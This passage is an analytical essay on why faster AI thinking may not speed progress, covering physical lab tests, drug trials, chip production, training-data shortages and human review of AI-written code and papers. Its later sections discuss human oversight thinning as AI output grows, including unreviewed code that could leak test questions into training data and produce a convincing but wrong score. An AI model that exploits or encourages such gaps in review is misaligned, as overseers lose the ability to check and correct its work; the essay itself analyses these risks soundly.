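The fast proxy beats the accurate test because it can examine a hundred times as many candidates. But making it another ten times faster helps no more than raising its correlation from 0.5 to 0.6, because the highest score rises more and more slowly as candidates are added, and half of any increase comes from errors in the test. Using the two tests together works better. If the company used the fast proxy to choose ten candidates out of 1,000, and a perfectly accurate test to choose among those ten, the winner's expected quality would be about 2.7.

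The example assumes that the proxy is as informative about exceptional candidates as about ordinary ones. FourCastNet's failure with strong storms shows that this may be false. If so, an AI that searches more widely could find mostly candidates that score well only because the proxy is wrong about them, and faster thinking would add little.

Simulation therefore speeds up progress only as far as the simulator is accurate in the cases that matter, and correcting it takes measurements. For the racing drone, 50 seconds of flight were enough. For a drug, the simulator may predict patients' health several years after treatment, and researchers have to wait that long to check the prediction.

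## Tests in the physical world, from laboratories to chip factories

Simulation can reduce the number of physical tests, but someone still has to grow the cells, heat the powders or treat the patients. Faster thinking reduces some causes of delay in these tests much more than others.

### What makes a physical test slow

Some of the time a physical test takes goes to the process itself. Yeast takes hours to grow, and weak bones may take years to break. Equipment and materials cause other delays, for instance when a machine is busy, a chemical is out of stock or nobody has programmed the robot. Tests on people also have to wait for volunteers and regulators.

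| Cause of delay | Can AI shorten it? | Can more tests run in parallel? | Can AI avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, reaction or disease | Only by finding an earlier sign of the result | Yes, if they don't depend on one another | Sometimes, by predicting the result well enough to skip the test |
| Equipment and materials | Yes, with better planning and programming | Yes, with more machines | Partly, by using what is already in stock |
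| Recruitment and regulation | A little, for example by preparing documents | Yes, with more hospitals | Partly, by designing treatments that need smaller trials |

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics but only 30% in commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast AI would speed up mathematics 10-fold and aviation 1.4-fold. Duraisamy gives the percentages as illustrations and accepts that they could change as AI improves.

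Preparing a physical test can involve a lot of thinking. At the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and filters samples for battery research. In June 2026, PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* introduced AutoLabs, a group of AI agents that writes the instructions from a plain-language description. If preparation took three weeks and the experiment one, cutting preparation to a day would make the whole test 3.5 times faster.

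AutoLabs is not yet that reliable. The robot fully carried out only two of the five test experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. A person still reviews each plan before it runs.

### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

The best-known automated laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots make inorganic powders that computers have predicted to be stable. AI proposes a recipe, the robots try it, and a program examines the product and adjusts the recipe if the attempt failed. In November 2023, the A-Lab's creators announced that it had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, Chemistry World reported.

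Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" with the analysis. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Different compounds can give similar patterns, and Palgrave doubted that the program had interpreted them correctly. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University reviewed the results with several colleagues. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues), uses the A-Lab as its main example of the pitfalls of automated discovery.

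Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's creators, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. His team later rechecked the patterns by hand and published a correction. Briefly's summary, *Author correction*, reports that the program had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive. The correction also explains that "new" meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* reports 36 compounds from 57 targets.

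A 63% success rate is still impressive for a laboratory that ran without people for 17 days. The correction weakens the claim of discovery much more, because making known materials quickly does not add new ones. People also took far longer to establish what the A-Lab had made than the robots took to make it.

### Six rounds in six months

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make proteins. Their method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the protein-making machinery of bacteria without the living cells. The machinery needs a mixture of DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients, and small changes to the mixture can have large effects.

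Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the search in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, and software rejected any that the robots could not carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then mixed the ingredients, kept them at 30°C for about 20 hours and measured how much fluorescent protein each recipe produced. Each plastic plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes. GPT-5 analyzed the results, wrote notes and designed the next batch.

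The cost of the protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram over six rounds, which took six months and covered 480 plates. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Six incubations of 20 hours take five days, or about 3% of the six months. Even the last three rounds, which together took two months, averaged about 20 days each. The search was slow because the robots had to process up to 146 plates in a round, and people had to prepare materials and fix problems between rounds. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Better planning and more machines could make such a search many times faster before the 20-hour incubation became the main limit.

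People still did much of the work:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that controlled the robots.
- They prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and bought new chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested.
- When some liquids formed solid particles or came out in uneven amounts, they tested replacements by hand.
- They improved the DNA and the bacterial extract between the third and fourth rounds.
- They retested promising recipes by hand in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen and produces more protein. The $422 figure comes from tubes.

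It is hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing Jewett's record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises these changes, but the better DNA and extract arrived in the same round. In some rounds the laboratory ran the designs that another AI model rated best, but the ratings did not clearly predict which designs would do well. Costs also fell in two rounds where the laboratory chose among the valid designs at random. Running a simple statistical search in parallel, like the one that did about as well as an AI agent on Karpathy's task, would show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

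The recipe also needs more work before it is useful for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve of them. A standard test clearly showed six, and a more sensitive method detected nine.

### Quick reactions and slow ones

Some chemical reactions finish in minutes, so the search can go much faster. In May 2026 researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described PoLARIS, an automated laboratory that makes tiny light-emitting crystals inside moving droplets. The laboratory ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make the crystals brighter, using each result to adjust the next recipe, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

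That is one experiment every six minutes. At this pace, a chain of 100 experiments, each dependent on the one before, would take ten hours. If each experiment needed a 20-hour incubation, the chain would take at least 83 days, however many robots the laboratory had.

Thinking speed also matters less when tests take longer. An extra minute of thinking before each experiment would make the droplet search about 17% longer, but would add less than 0.1% to a search with 20-hour tests. When tests are slow, an AI can think for a long time about each one without delaying the search much, so the quality of its choices matters much more than how fast it makes them.

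Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that chooses experiments on yeast. It searched about 60,000 known facts for patterns and produced 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast under stress, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers tested hypotheses about only five of the 16 amino acids. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) reports that each variant needed ten cultures and about 20 hours of growth.

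Some predictions were correct, including that arginine would make caffeine more harmful to the yeast. Others were wrong. For example, the system predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine protected the cells. The system also found that an earlier experiment had already answered one of its questions, so the laboratory could skip that test. People prepared the basic solutions, carried some of the plates between machines and checked the plans for safety.

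The Chalmers system had 1,933 hypotheses, but its laboratory could test only a few. In August 2026, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University described the same mismatch across science. He proposes linking laboratories so that they can learn from one another's results and repeat fewer experiments.

Robots can also save time by sharing machines efficiently. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has AI agents that plan DNA experiments, write the control programs and schedule more than 20 kinds of equipment. 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026) reports that one project took 11,382 machine operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without errors. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) adds that AutoDNA completed concurrent experiments 3.2 times faster, probably because machines spent less time idle. People still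 restocked the chemicals and maintained the equipment. Reading back the right data is also an unusually clear test of success, and the A-Lab had no comparable test.

### Whether better drugs would mean shorter trials

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase I checks its safety in a small group and often takes months. Phase II looks for signs that it works, which can take up to two years. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group and often takes one to four years.

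In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that trials could become much faster as AI designs better drugs, perhaps taking about a year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may raise that share. But a company with an excellent drug still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see how the drug affects the people who take it.

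Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is a good test of the argument because researchers can already predict which drugs will work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. About 84% of phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few people break a bone in any one year, so researchers need many patients and a long time to show that a drug prevents fractures. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials.

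This shows that a high chance of success does not by itself shorten a trial. A more effective drug can, because a larger effect is easier to detect. Suppose 4% of patients on the existing treatment break a bone within three years. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 3%, a trial needs about 14,000 people, but to detect a fall to 2% it needs only about 3,000. If the company still recruited 14,000, it could detect the larger effect after about eight months.

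So Amodei's figure of a year is possible for a phase III trial of a very effective drug. But the calculation leaves out the time to recruit patients and assumes that the drug starts working at once. Eight months would also be too short to reveal side effects that take years to appear.

Higher success rates would also speed up medicine, even if no trial became shorter. A company that tests one drug at a time, with each test taking six years, waits an average of 60 years for a success if 10% of drugs succeed, but only 12 if half do. A rich company could instead test ten drugs at once. Even at a 10% success rate, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success in six years, so better drugs would mainly save it money rather than time.

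Another way to shorten trials is to measure something that changes earlier than the patient's health, such as the amount of cancer left in the blood. Regulators need evidence that such a proxy predicts what happens to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted proxies in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. A 2015 study cited by Asimov Press found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, and attributed this to the shorter trials. AI might therefore help most with diseases where doctors can see results quickly, and least with ageing, where a trial could take decades.

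AI may also need more human trials before it can design much better drugs. Asimov Press points out that most AI systems for drug design are trained on data from animals and cells in dishes, which are imperfect stand-ins for patients. Small early trials could provide better data, since they show both how a drug behaves in the body and whether it works. Companies can run many of these trials at once, but each improvement in the AI would then have to wait for a round of them.

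### Faster chips and more factories

AI researchers who run out of experimental compute could develop better chips or build more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might help with both. Either way, better AI would lead to more computing power, which would then produce better AI. Each of the two feedback loops has its own delay.

| What AI improves | Work AI would take over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
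|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining the materials | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

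Forethought calls the percentages and gains very rough, and they ignore obstacles such as regulation. A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. For chip technology, Forethought estimates that each doubling of research effort has historically doubled the computing power a dollar buys about five times. For chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots and factories, and better robot designs would add to that.

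The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest to start. If a chip factory takes three years to build, an AI company that trains a new generation of models every three months could train 12 generations before the factory made any chips. The 80% is the estimated probability that growth in chip production would eventually speed up, which could happen even if growth were slow in the first few years.

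Better chips would also raise the ceilings in the economic models, but only after a manufacturer had made them and the AI company had installed enough to make a difference.

Some improvements in chipmaking take much less time than others. A manufacturer can often start making a new design from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, immediately. A new machine from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest patterns on chips, has to be built and installed in a factory before it can be used. Forethought expects AI to take over the quick work early and then invent ways to speed up the slower work.

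Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- AI software alone never gives rise to acceleration. Progress speeds up slowly as robots build more factories, and eventually becomes very fast.
- Software improves rapidly but stalls after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Progress then waits for chips and factories.
- Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips and build factories, so there is hardly a pause.

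The last scenario depends on shortening the delays, and there is little evidence that this is possible. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. It takes this as a sign that chip production might one day double as quickly, but concedes that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain cannot run many different programs. Engineers would also have to test any faster way of building factories on real factories, and the first test would proceed at close to today's pace.

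### Whether AI can do without experience of the world

Physical tests give AI systems data to learn from as well as answers about particular ideas. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a lack of such data would slow AI progress even inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he thinks AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous chip clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

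Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering an AI's questions. He suspects that AI developers would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt at training on them would fail, and that learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. Many such delays could add several years to an intelligence explosion.

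Transformer, an AI news site, gives two examples that support Reed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because companies had to test them safely on real roads. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for training AI models, says the work depends on a small number of human experts. He warns that if companies rush it, "you'll just produce slop."

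A 2026 essay from Forethought argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. But people show that much more efficient learning is possible. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. The essay predicts that AI researchers will find a similarly efficient method using tasks inside a computer.

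Sceptics reply that skills learned from digital tasks may not work in the physical world. The essay responds by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained on chess is useless at Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. A company could develop a learning method on digital tasks, then use it to train a model for each physical job with a modest amount of real data.

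The essay estimates that collecting that data would not take long. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. Companies might refuse to share their recordings with an AI developer, but the essay expects companies in most competitive industries to end up sharing them. It predicts that AI would learn to do most of the work in those industries within a year of the explosion.

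The 300 years of recordings would provide many examples of how managers handle ordinary problems. They would not show how a ten-year project turns out, because each of the thousand managers would be recorded for only four months.

The essay also acknowledges two problems for AI research itself. First, AI learned today's methods from millions of human posts, tutorials and programs, which wouldn't exist for a method that AI had just invented. It might therefore be worse at using its own inventions than human ones. Second, companies now improve their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate good work. Once AI is better than the experts, it would have to create better examples itself, which takes more computing.

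According to the essay, both problems slow each step by about the same factor, so progress still accelerates. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. If both steps took 50% longer, they would last six months and 1.5 months. By the essay's estimate, such problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion.

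This is convincing if a shortage of data multiplies the length of each step, but not if it adds a fixed wait. The table compares the two cases using invented numbers, assuming that each step would take half as long as the one before without the shortage.

| Step | No data shortage (months) | Each step 50% longer (months) | Two months of data collection per step (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
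| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15.5 |

If each step includes a fixed two-month wait, no step can take less than two months, so the acceleration fades. Forethought and Reed disagree mainly about whether AI research would involve waits like this. Forethought thinks it mostly would not, because an AI company can watch its own research, create practice tasks for any weakness and test the result on its own computers. Reed thinks research skill comes from slower kinds of experience, which AI can't gain by practising in a data centre.

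They are closer on how AI would reach that point. The essay accepts that missing data could significantly delay the full automation of AI research, because AI has plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research taste. A reader of the essay went further and suggested that an intelligence explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, since the best choice of experiments keeps changing as a field advances. If so, the efficient learning method that Forethought expects an explosion to produce would have to exist before the explosion could begin.

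## Human review of AI output in software and science

Computers can test most new code within minutes, but a developer may wait much longer for a colleague to read it. Software companies keep detailed records of this wait. A developer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can comment on and approve before the company merges it into its shared code.

### Why a small rise in output can cause a long delay

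Imagine a reviewer who can clear 10 pull requests a day, while her colleagues submit 7 a day on average. If the requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to approval:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With these invented figures, the average wait is 1/(10 − 7), or 0.33 days. If AI raises submissions by 30%, to 9.1 a day, the average wait more than triples to 1.11 days, even though the reviewer works as fast as before and can still handle everything that arrives.

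| Submissions per day | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average time to approval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.33 |
| 9.1 | 91% | 1.11 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

The delay grows so quickly because submissions come in bunches. At 7 a day, the reviewer has 30% of her time free and can catch up after a busy morning. At 9.1 a day, she has only 9% free, so the next bunch often arrives before she has cleared the last one. Longer reviews also reduce her free time, so if each one took 5% longer, the average time would rise from 1.11 days to 2.4.

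In the ten-day research cycle, AI that thought 30 times faster gave a group's reviewers 2.4 times as much work each year. If they had been busy 70% of the time before, they would now need about 1.7 times as many hours as they have. The group would have to find more reviewers, review less carefully or let AI do some of the reviewing, all of which software companies have tried.

### Slower review at 700 companies

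Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard University, studied more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data cover 300 million work events between 2021 and March 2026. The companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare their work before and after adoption, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*.

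After companies introduced agents that write and submit code on their own, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.0 to 10.5 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how quickly companies completed tasks and major features, and the tasks had not become larger or more complex.

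Each pull request also took more work. Reviewers left 35% more comments, and the share of pull requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled. Companies responded by increasing the share of employees who review code by 14%. In the simple queue, 23% more submissions and 14% more capacity would produce a 49% longer wait if reviewers had been busy about 84% of the time beforehand. This makes the result plausible, though the formula ignores the longer reviews and the time authors spend on corrections.

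Slower review does not fully explain why companies finished no more software. Even if each pull request takes three and a half days longer, a company that keeps merging 23% more of them should still complete more work over a year. The extra pull requests may have achieved little, or reviewing them may have left people less time for their own projects.

Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells tools for measuring engineers' work, suggests other explanations. Companies may be using AI mostly on low-risk work, or spending the time saved on tests and old problems. Planning and design may also delay new features. Jellyfish was discussing an earlier version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and said pull requests were moving faster at the time. The slowdown in review may therefore have appeared only as agents became more common.

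### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

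Review changed much more than the target implied.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at the company (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

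People did at least as many careful reviews overall as before. The share of pull requests they commented on fell by about half, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so they commented on roughly 1.7 times as many. But the company also had 1.5 times as many reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month while approving twice as many without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had time for only a few careful reviews, however much code arrived.

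The company also kept its delays down by having fewer pull requests wait for a careful review, which remained slow. In 2025 the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from first commit to merging, but this figure later fell. For merged pull requests that a person had commented on, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the surge to 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

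### Why the usual signs of quality hardly changed

Developers merged 91% of pull requests before the surge and 85% afterwards, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is poor evidence of quality because it can stay high when reviewers become more lenient. The revert rate is more informative, since mistakes that a careless reviewer lets through may have to be undone later.

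The number of reverts, which undo earlier changes, can rise even as their share of all changes falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI and 1.4 times as many reverts.

He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes needed more repairs. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after merging other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so developers who used AI seem mainly to have been busier. These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but they would not reveal working code that will be hard to change later. Developers may also have used AI mostly for safer changes.

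AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author, but did not go through more rounds of revision. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that one reason is that reviewers now often don't know how carefully the author has checked the AI's work. They used to read code less closely when they trusted its author, but one developer now treats every change as if an intern had written it.

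### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code turned into new versions of software. The study covers more than 100,000 developers and combines records from GitHub, a site where developers share code, with Microsoft's data on AI tool use. It matches each AI adopter with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately.

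The table shows developers' activity after adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Activity relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each later step, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which corresponds to an r of −3 in the production function used earlier for AI research. If the two inputs have equal weights, even unlimited AI output would raise a step's output by only 26%.

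This is a much tighter limit than the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 implies. But it is about how well AI-written code can replace people's later work on it, whereas Epoch's argument was about how well thinking can replace experiments. The estimate also comes from the pattern of shrinking gains, not from measured review times. A team that releases monthly might put twice as much into each version without releasing more often.

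Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has broadly increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

### What the results have in common

The studies by Chen and Stratton and by Demirer and colleagues both found that writing code sped up much more than finishing software. Their estimates differ partly because Chen and Stratton averaged over whole companies, including employees who rarely used AI, while Demirer and colleagues followed individual adopters on GitHub. The study by He and colleagues did not measure finished software, but it had the most detailed data on review. The company it covered paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so the researchers regard its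 gains as an upper bound for the industry.

Only Chen and Stratton observed slower review and unchanged output at the same companies, but this does not prove one caused the other. None of these studies assigned AI at random. METR's developer trials did, but they measured time per task, not what happened to the code afterwards.

Short review times for AI-written code can mean that nobody looked closely, rather than that AI made review faster. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that open-source projects closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent about ten times faster than those from people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

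The evidence closest to AI research comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The gap was much larger for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The study covers public code, and leading AI companies may review their private code differently.

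### More manuscripts for scientists to judge

Scientists check one another's work through peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to read a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. A December 2025 study in *Science* of more than two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) found that scientists who used language models posted 36–60% more manuscripts, according to an essay by the neuroscientist Tim Requarth in *Persuasion*.

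The study also suggests that reviewers have lost a quick way to judge quality. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among papers written with AI, they are less likely to be. Good prose was once a rough sign of careful work. If AI can produce good prose without that work, an expert has to examine the research itself, just as code reviewers can no longer rely on an author's record.

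Rejected papers add to reviewers' workload because authors often send them to another journal. Suppose, hypothetically, that journals accept half of the manuscripts they receive and authors keep submitting until one accepts. Each manuscript then goes through two rounds of review on average. If AI led to 40% more manuscripts and journals accepted only a third each time, the average would rise to three rounds and total reviewing would roughly double.

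Requarth also describes a 2026 study in *Nature* of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the tools did not necessarily cause the threefold difference. The results suggest that publication counts are a poor measure of scientific progress, because many papers can examine the same well-documented questions.

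### An hour of correction before 108 ideas

Experts can also check a question before an AI starts work on it. In September 2026, *Nature* published a feature on AI "co-scientists", systems that propose hypotheses and experiments. Infobae recounts the feature's example of Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, who used Google's Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein overactive in most cancers. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one.

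The remaining idea surprised the laboratory. Other researchers were trying to dissolve the clumps of protein that help switch on the gene, but Co-Scientist proposed sticking the clumps together until the cell could no longer read the DNA.

Pertl and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system. It had treated the protein clumps as the drug instead of the target, and as always switching genes on, when some switch them off. Without the correction, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. Noticing these mistakes required someone who knew cancer biology.

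Weeks later, Pertl ran the same request within the time and budget limits of a doctoral project, and Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis. Its earlier selection had not accounted for whether she had the time and money to test the winning hypothesis. This is only one example, and a poor result under tight limits does not make that hypothesis wrong. Still, it shows why a system that generates ideas overnight can leave researchers with little they can test.

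*Nature*'s feature also raises the longer-term problem that judging AI's ideas may require more expertise than before, while students have fewer chances to gain it by doing the work themselves. If so, a shortage of reviewers could worsen as AI takes over more of the research.

### Letting AI review AI

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that software companies no longer need human review to ensure quality, because coding agents can now read, test and repair code themselves. If AI reviewers are good enough, review would speed up along with writing, and a backlog of unreviewed code need not form.

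By March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used AI for some code review, but AI agents wrote only 23% of review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing. In an earlier survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84% of developers who often used AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on reviews. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security now hold up her team more than writing code does.

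The company that He and colleagues studied is the best test so far of large-scale automated review. AI reviewed 84% of its pull requests, people looked less closely, and reverts did not become a larger share of the work. This result is equally compatible with AI reviewers catching most serious mistakes, AI writing code that had few of them, or faults that nobody had found by April 2026. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. Planting known faults in code and counting how many each reviewer finds would show more clearly how well the reviewers work.

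Evidence from AI research is mixed. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections to the agents' papers as human experts did, but one recommended accepting early drafts of work that the experts rejected. Besides finding faults, code review teaches colleagues how the code works, so a company whose staff stop doing it might have fewer people able to step in when the AI fails.

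### Mistakes that reviewers share

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 80 of 100 faulty changes. If their mistakes are independent, four faulty changes get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

A reviewer is especially likely to repeat the writer's mistakes when both start from the same misunderstanding. Co-Scientist would have both generated and rejected strategies based on its mistaken idea of what the protein clumps were for, so its own selection could not have corrected the error. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands what a program should do may write tests that an incorrect program passes.

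An AI reviewer might share fewer of the writer's mistakes if it is a model from another company, or if it sees the original request without the writer's explanation. Programs that apply fixed rules, such as proof checkers, avoid shared mistakes if people have stated the task correctly.

### Saving human review for risky changes

A company can also limit human review to work where mistakes would do serious damage. *Agentic Code Review*, an essay for software developers, argues that a side project with a dozen users needs far less review than a ten-year-old system on which a business depends. Likewise, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer review.

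Because delays grow steeply in a busy queue, removing a few items can shorten them a lot. If the reviewer with 9.1 submissions a day no longer had to read a quarter of them, the average time would fall from 1.11 days to 0.31, slightly less than before AI arrived. The gain would be smaller if the company removed only easy changes, because the remaining ones would take longer to review on average. If that cut her capacity from 10 a day to 8, the average time would be 0.85 days.

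Someone has to recognise which changes are risky, and a few lines can do more damage than a large new feature. Projects can also limit which changes enter the review queue. *the final bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. This protects reviewers' time but gives up some of the extra output that AI makes possible.

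Selective review could work well for AI research. If code for a five-minute training run crashes, the researchers find out quickly and lose little. The code may not need human review until they want to use the idea in a large run or add it to the company's shared programs. The danger is a fault that produces a convincing but wrong result, such as test questions leaking into the training data. The run would finish normally, the score would improve, and later experiments could build on the mistake before anyone read the code.

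## Human oversight of AI development and the time it takes

Overseeing AI development as a whole takes time, just as reviewing individual pieces of code or research does. Slow tests provide some of that time, because regulators can prepare for the result while a company waits years for a drug trial or a chip factory. But AI companies improve their models mainly with tests on their own computers, so AI could become much more capable even if physical tests stay just as slow.

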